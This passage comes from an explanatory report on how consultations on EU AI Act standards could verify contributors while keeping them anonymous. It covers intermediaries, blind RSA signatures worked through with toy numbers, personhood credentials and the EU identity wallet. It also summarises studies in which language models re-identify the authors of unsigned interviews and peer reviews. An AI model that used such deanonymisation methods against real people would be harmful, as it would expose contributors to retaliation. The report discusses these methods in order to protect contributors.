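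### The state of JTC 21's work

EN 18286, on quality management for companies that provide AI systems, replaced ISO/IEC 42001 for this purpose. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July as the first published standard supporting the AI Act. It took legal effect on 14 October 2026, when the Commission's decision appeared in the EU's Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It was the first AI Act standard to have legal effect, and there is still no official public list of the people who drafted it.

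The Commission had wanted the remaining standards by 2025, but in July 2026 those on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, bias, datasets, cybersecurity and conformity assessment were still drafts, according to Portail Qualité's list. ETUC says the risk management text alone had drawn more than 400 requests to reconsider earlier decisions by the end of 2025. The Commission blamed much of the delay on a shortage of technical experts. That shortage makes it harder to turn away the companies that employ them.

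The EU has since amended the Act, in July 2026, to give everyone more time, and the law will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated this October. In October the Commission also proposed cutting the average time for writing a European standard from six years to four and making it easier for smaller firms to take part, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). Tighter deadlines could favour companies that can assign several full-time experts to a draft, unless the reform also pays for others to keep up.

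## Ways to verify contributors without publishing their names

The secretariat of a standards committee knows who its members are even when the public doesn't. Consultations and surveys can likewise check contributors' names without publishing them. The designs differ mainly in whether the organiser, an outside body or nobody could still connect a contributor's name to their words.

### Personal links

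The simplest design is for the organiser to email each eligible person a single-use link that accepts one response. The Leiden Declaration's *Sign the Declaration* page lets researchers sign an open statement with a single-use link that expires after 20 minutes, or through ORCID, a register of researchers. The signatures are public, but the same check would work if they were kept private.

An emailed link shows only that somebody with access to the mailbox responded. A university address is fair evidence that its holder works at a university, but anyone can open many free email accounts. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that hosts open letters, uses an email check, spam and duplicate filters, and staff review for every signature it publishes. It reserves "verified" for signers it has contacted directly or who have publicly declared that they signed. Organisers who describe their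 input as verified should say what they checked.

A personal link can leave a record that connects names to answers. The organiser can reduce this risk by storing the used links and the answers in separate tables with no shared ID. It must also delete the timestamps, or someone could match the fifth link used to the fifth answer received. Respondents can't check whether the organiser has done any of this, so they have to trust the organiser.

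### Trusted intermediaries

A contributor who doesn't trust the organiser may trust a union, university or non-profit to act as an intermediary. The intermediary checks where she works, removes her name and passes on her text with a note such as "employee of a large AI developer". It can also relay officials' questions to her. The people who ran the February 2026 letter by Google and OpenAI employees did the first of these steps, checking where signatories worked. They said they had no affiliation with any AI company, political party or advocacy group, Engadget reported.

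Verification can leave records that identify a contributor. A confirmation sent to a work address passes through the employer's mail system, so an employee worried about being identified would do better to send a payslip from a personal email account. A court could also order the intermediary to hand over its records. It is safer to split the work between two intermediaries. The first checks the contributor's job and gives her a random number without seeing her text. The second receives the text with the number, and asks the first only whether the number is valid. Neither can connect her to the text unless they pool their records.

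The 2024 "right to warn" letter asked for a "verifiably anonymous process" for raising concerns, according to Computing's *Staff at top AI companies sign letter calling for more transparency*. If "verifiably" means that employees could confirm that nobody can trace them, a promise from an intermediary is not enough.

### Partial and delayed disclosure

One option is unattributed input, where the organiser lists the participants but does not say who contributed what. Readers can then count how many participants work for the companies concerned. This gives contributors little protection in a small, mixed group, where a paragraph about chip supply probably came from the only member who works for a chip maker. It gives them none when the group is unanimous, since everyone on the list then holds the published view.

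Another option is to release names after a delay, as the Federal Reserve does by publishing its meeting transcripts after five years. Readers eventually learn who was right, and nobody can put pressure on the speakers while the decision is open. But five years is short for a young researcher who will still be looking for work at the same few companies. Contributors are also exposed if the organiser changes the terms after they have spoken, as the Federal Reserve did.

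A contributor can choose when to reveal her name, if at all. She joins her name to a long random number, puts both through a one-way function (a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse) and publishes the result beside her unsigned comment. If she later wants credit, she reveals the name and number, and anyone can repeat the calculation to check that the results match. If she never does, the published result doesn't identify her. Without the random number, her employer could run the function on a list of its staff and see whose name matched.

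An organiser can also publish comments without names but require authors to state their sector, funding and any conflicts of interest. An intermediary can then check a sample of the answers against documents.

Each published detail also makes a contributor easier to identify. Suppose 400 employees of eight AI companies respond, spread evenly across companies, job types and levels of seniority. Publishing the employer leaves 50 people who could have written a given comment. Adding one of five job types leaves ten, and adding one of five levels of seniority leaves two. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites an older finding that postcode, date of birth and gender together single out 87 per cent of Americans. An organiser could publish a combination of details only if at least, say, ten contributors share it, and merge categories otherwise.

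Some contributors need less checking than others. In *Governments Should Mandate Tiered Anonymity on Social-Media Platforms*, Khachaturov, Schnyder and Mullins (2025) propose that small accounts stay pseudonymous, larger ones prove their identity privately to the platform, and the largest also submit to fact-checking. Their evidence is that volunteer moderators on Reddit impose stricter entry rules as communities grow. This suggests that such rules are workable, but it doesn't show that they reduce misinformation.

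A consultation could accept arguments from anyone and ask for private proof of identity only when officials want to rely on a person's testimony or count that person in a percentage.

### Blind signatures

A blind signature lets an organiser certify that a comment comes from an eligible person without being able to find out which one. It works like an envelope lined with carbon paper. A voter seals her ballot inside, an official checks her identity and signs the outside, and the signature goes through to the ballot. She then takes the ballot out and drops it in the box. The cryptographer David Chaum introduced the digital version for untraceable payments, as Denis, Jacobs and Wood (2023) note in *RSA Blind Signatures*, a specification for programmers.

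The specification uses RSA, a widely used kind of cryptography. In a toy version, the organiser multiplies two primes, 3 and 11, to get 33. It publishes 33 and the exponent 3, and keeps a second exponent, 7, secret. Every calculation keeps only the remainder after dividing by 33. The exponents are chosen to undo each other, so raising a number to the power of 7 and then cubing the result gives the original number. The organiser signs a number by raising it to the power of 7, and anyone can check the signature by cubing it.

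1. The safety researcher picks a random token, 5, and a random blinding number, 2. She cubes the blinding number to get 8 and multiplies it by the token to get 40, which leaves a remainder of 7. She sends the 7 to the organiser under her own name.
2. The organiser checks that she is eligible and has not asked before. It signs the 7 by raising it to the power of 7, which gives 823,543 and leaves a remainder of 28. It sends her the 28 and ticks her off the list.
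3. She divides 28 by her blinding number, 2, and gets 14. This is the organiser's signature on her token, which it has never seen.
4. Some days later, without logging in, she submits her comment with the token 5 and the signature 14.
5. The organiser cubes 14 to get 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5. That matches the token, so the comment comes from someone on the list. It marks the token as used and rejects any other comment that carries it.

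The division in step 3 works because the blinding number, 2, was cubed before use. Signing undoes the cube, so the organiser's reply is 2 times the signature on 5.

The organiser has the numbers 7 and 28 beside her name, and 5 and 14 beside a comment. It can't connect them, because every usable token has a blinding number that would have produced the 7 she sent. For example, the token 2 and the blinding number 26 also give 7. No amount of computing power would therefore show which token she chose. Somebody who worked out the secret exponent could forge tokens, but still couldn't tell from the numbers who had written the genuine comments.

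Real systems use numbers more than 600 digits long, so that nobody can work out the secret exponent from the public numbers. They also scramble the token before signing it. Without that step, a forger could pick 4 as a signature, cube it to get 64, and present the remainder, 31, as a valid token. The protocol in the RFC Editor's *RFC 9474* needs only one exchange between the two sides, and the server learns nothing about the message. Companies already sell this. According to Persona's *Blind RSA* documentation, the identity-checking firm knows which platform is asking when it issues a token, but blind signatures prevent it from linking that request to the token's later use.

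The mathematics protects only the link between the two steps, and an organiser could get around it.

- It could sign each person's token with a different secret key and later see which key fits. It should therefore publish a single key in advance, so that everyone can check her signature against it.
- If one person collects a token on Monday and one comment arrives on Tuesday, the timing gives her away. The organiser should issue all the tokens before it opens the consultation, and contributors should comment from a different connection.
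- Whoever holds the secret key can sign tokens for people who don't exist. A separate body should issue the tokens and publish how many it issued, so that outsiders can compare that number with the number of comments.
- The organiser still knows who collected a token, which could be awkward if few people did. A professional society could give every member one at renewal, whether or not she meant to comment.

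Blind signatures can also certify a contributor's affiliation. If the issuer signs tokens for company employees with one key and tokens for academics with another, the signature proves which group a token was issued to, so the consultation doesn't have to rely on self-reported affiliation. But a token can't prove who wrote the comment, because its owner can sell it or attach it to a text that a lobbyist or a chatbot drafted.

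### Personhood credentials and the EU wallet

A blind-signed token serves one consultation. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a reusable digital credential that proves its holder is a person and reveals nothing else about her. A government or another trusted body would issue it after a check that includes an offline step, such as appearing in person. The holder would then prove to a website that she has one by using zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing why.

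Adler and colleagues require that each issuer give a person at most one credential, and that she have a different pseudonym on each website. A consultation site would recognise her if she came back, so it could refuse a second response or ask her a follow-up question. It couldn't connect her to her account on another site, even if the sites and the issuer shared their records. Estonia's national identity card also uses cryptography, but it isn't meant to hide which cardholder is acting.

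A personhood credential would have stopped a student from inventing millions of supporters of net neutrality, but it wouldn't establish eligibility, such as whether a commenter works in AI or whether someone paid her to comment. Someone who qualified with five issuers could also comment five times unless the organiser accepted credentials from only one of them. The scheme relies on a 2024 assumption that AI systems can neither pass as people offline nor break good cryptography, and organisers will need to keep rechecking the part about cryptography.

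The EU is building something close to this with its digital identity wallet, a phone app for storing official documents. Adler and colleagues count it among projects that aim to disclose as little as possible. According to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026), it will hold disability certificates and education records as well as identity cards. If the finished wallet lets people show one fact at a time, a respondent could prove that she has a disability, or a doctorate in computer science, without giving her name.

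Member states were supposed to introduce the wallet by 24 December 2026. In September, Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported that three had delivered and the other 24 would miss the deadline. On 2 December, Latvian official Gatis Ozols said that practically no country would meet it because the European Commission was still working on the certification requirements. The two accounts may differ over whether an uncertified app counts. Organisers also can't yet be sure how private the wallet will be. Euronews asked in another September report, *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026), whether the EU could make it untraceable at all.

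The European Citizens' Initiative, through which EU citizens can ask the Commission to propose a law, already checks its signers privately, but by a more intrusive method. In 18 of the 27 member states, signers must give a state authority their name, address, date of birth, nationality and identity card or passport number, according to IPTF, a group connected with the Ethereum blockchain.

### How unsigned writing gives its author away

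All these designs hide the contributor's name but not the text, which may be enough to identify the author in a small field. Word-processor files also often record the author's name, so an agency that posts the file may publish the name too. Freedom of information requests can cover any records an organiser has kept. The UK health department, for example, needed a legal exemption to withhold the metadata from its vaping consultation. An organiser can't be made to release records it has already lawfully deleted.

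Matching unsigned writing to a person used to take a skilled investigator hours. Language models now do it in minutes, and Lermen and colleagues put the cost at $1 to $4 per person. Several teams have tested this on 1,250 interviews about the use of AI at work, which Anthropic published in December 2025 with identifying details removed. Li (*Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, 2026) used models with web search to match scientists' descriptions of their projects to published work. Lermen and colleagues did the same with a larger group, and also tested profiles from Hacker News, a technology forum, after removing direct identifiers.

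Nobody can be certain who the interviewees were, so *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) generated 822 artificial interviews from public facts about real people. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) removed web search. One of the researchers had co-chaired the programme of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2020, and had approval to study its reviews. ICML had never published the reviews or who wrote them, so no model could have memorised the answers.

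| Experiment | Material | Web search? | Authors identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 interviews with scientists | Yes | 6 interviews linked to specific publications (25%) |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 interviews with scientists | Yes | 9 (27%), with 2 wrong names |
| Lermen and colleagues | 338 Hacker News profiles | Yes | 226 (67%), with 25 wrong names |
| Wen and Li | 822 artificial interviews | Yes | 47–48% for the five best set-ups |
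| Desai and colleagues | 15,136 peer reviews | No | 55% for the best model, Claude Fable 5.2 |

These rates come from groups that do not represent the public. The Hacker News users had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages, so they were not trying to hide. Li, like Lermen and colleagues, picked scientists who had described particular projects. Across all 1,250 interviews, Wen and Li could verify only 43 matches, and *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-identification* (2026) found 53, so about 4 per cent of interviewees were identifiable. The risk falls mainly on people with a public record who write about their own work, and these are the people organisers of AI consultations most want to hear from.

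Well-known people are much easier to identify. Desai and colleagues had Fable 5.2 rate how familiar each reviewer's name was. It identified 76 per cent of the reviews by people it rated as most familiar and none by people it rated as unfamiliar. A junior employee is therefore fairly safe from being identified by strangers, but less safe from her employer, which has a short list of suspects and years of her emails.

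Published rosters make it easier to identify anonymous reviewers. ICML had posted a list of 3,672 reviewers. On a sample of 2,000 reviews, Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer in 55 per cent of cases without the list and 76 per cent with it. Some reviewers had opted out of the list, so the highest possible score with it was 84 per cent. The model therefore identified about nine in ten of the reviewers on the list.

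Removing names from the text gives contributors only limited protection. Wen and Li masked the names in a sample of interviews that models had been able to identify, and at least one model still identified 85 per cent of them. Paraphrasing works better. When Desai and colleagues had Google's Gemini 4 Argon paraphrase a smaller set of private reviews, the rates at which Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 identified the reviewers fell from about 41 to 15 per cent. Contributors can also avoid citing their own work. Among published reviews from other fields, Fable 5.2 identified 80 per cent of those that cited the reviewer's own work and 17 per cent of the rest.

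Wrong matches are a danger too. Suppose 2,000 people send unsigned comments and a model can recognise the writing of 100 of them. It names 50 of these correctly and five wrongly. It also gives a wrong name for 1 per cent of the other 1,900, or 19 people. In total, 24 of the 74 names are wrong. An employer who acted on them would punish some people who had written nothing, and they would find it hard to prove their innocence.

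An organiser could run such an attack on its own file before publishing, then warn the people it identifies or cut the passages that give them away. Lermen and colleagues recommend this kind of test before any irreversible release. But sending confidential comments to an AI company is a disclosure. An organiser could avoid that by running an open model on its own computers, but the only one Desai and colleagues tested named just 5 per cent of the ICML reviewers, so a test with it would have missed most of the danger.

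An unsigned comment that nobody can trace when it is published may be traceable a year later, as models improve. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 31 per cent of a set of Reddit comments, compared with 17 per cent for a model released less than two months earlier.

### Who is shut out, and who could demand the list

Any check excludes some people. Those without identity papers, a smartphone or a steady address would struggle to get a credential, and some of them, such as undocumented migrants, may be subject to the AI systems that a consultation is about. Adler and colleagues name equal access as one of four risks. They suggest several issuers, so that people can use a government document, their social connections or a biometric scan to get a credential. The EU wallet will be optional, according to Ozols.

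Optional verification can become compulsory in practice if officials ignore everyone who skips it. They could avoid this by reading every comment for its arguments and publishing separate totals for verified and unverified responses. People without identity documents could then still point out mistakes in the rule, even though they would not be counted in the verified total.

The other common objection is that verifying contributors creates a list of them. That list can leak, as the names of OpenReview's reviewers did, or a court or government can demand it. IPTF notes that online petition sites keep their signers' details in central databases and must obey orders to retain data. How much a thief or a court could learn depends on the design of the verification system.

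| Design | What the organiser's files would reveal |
|---|---|
| Personal links | Names and answers, unless the organiser has separated them |
| One intermediary | Unnamed texts, with the names in the intermediary's files |
| Two intermediaries | Unnamed texts, with the names recoverable only from both intermediaries' files together |
| Names released after a delay | Names and statements |
| Blind signatures | Who collected a token, but not what anyone wrote |
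| Personhood credentials | Pseudonyms that work only on that site |

The list of people who collected tokens could still harm someone whose employer had told staff not to take part. But institutions that forgo such a check usually adopt a less careful one. Adler and colleagues warn that institutions overwhelmed by fake accounts may resort to systems that tie a person's legal identity to everything she does online. Credentials carry a similar danger if one issuer controls them, because a government that could refuse or cancel a critic's credential could exclude her from every consultation that required one.
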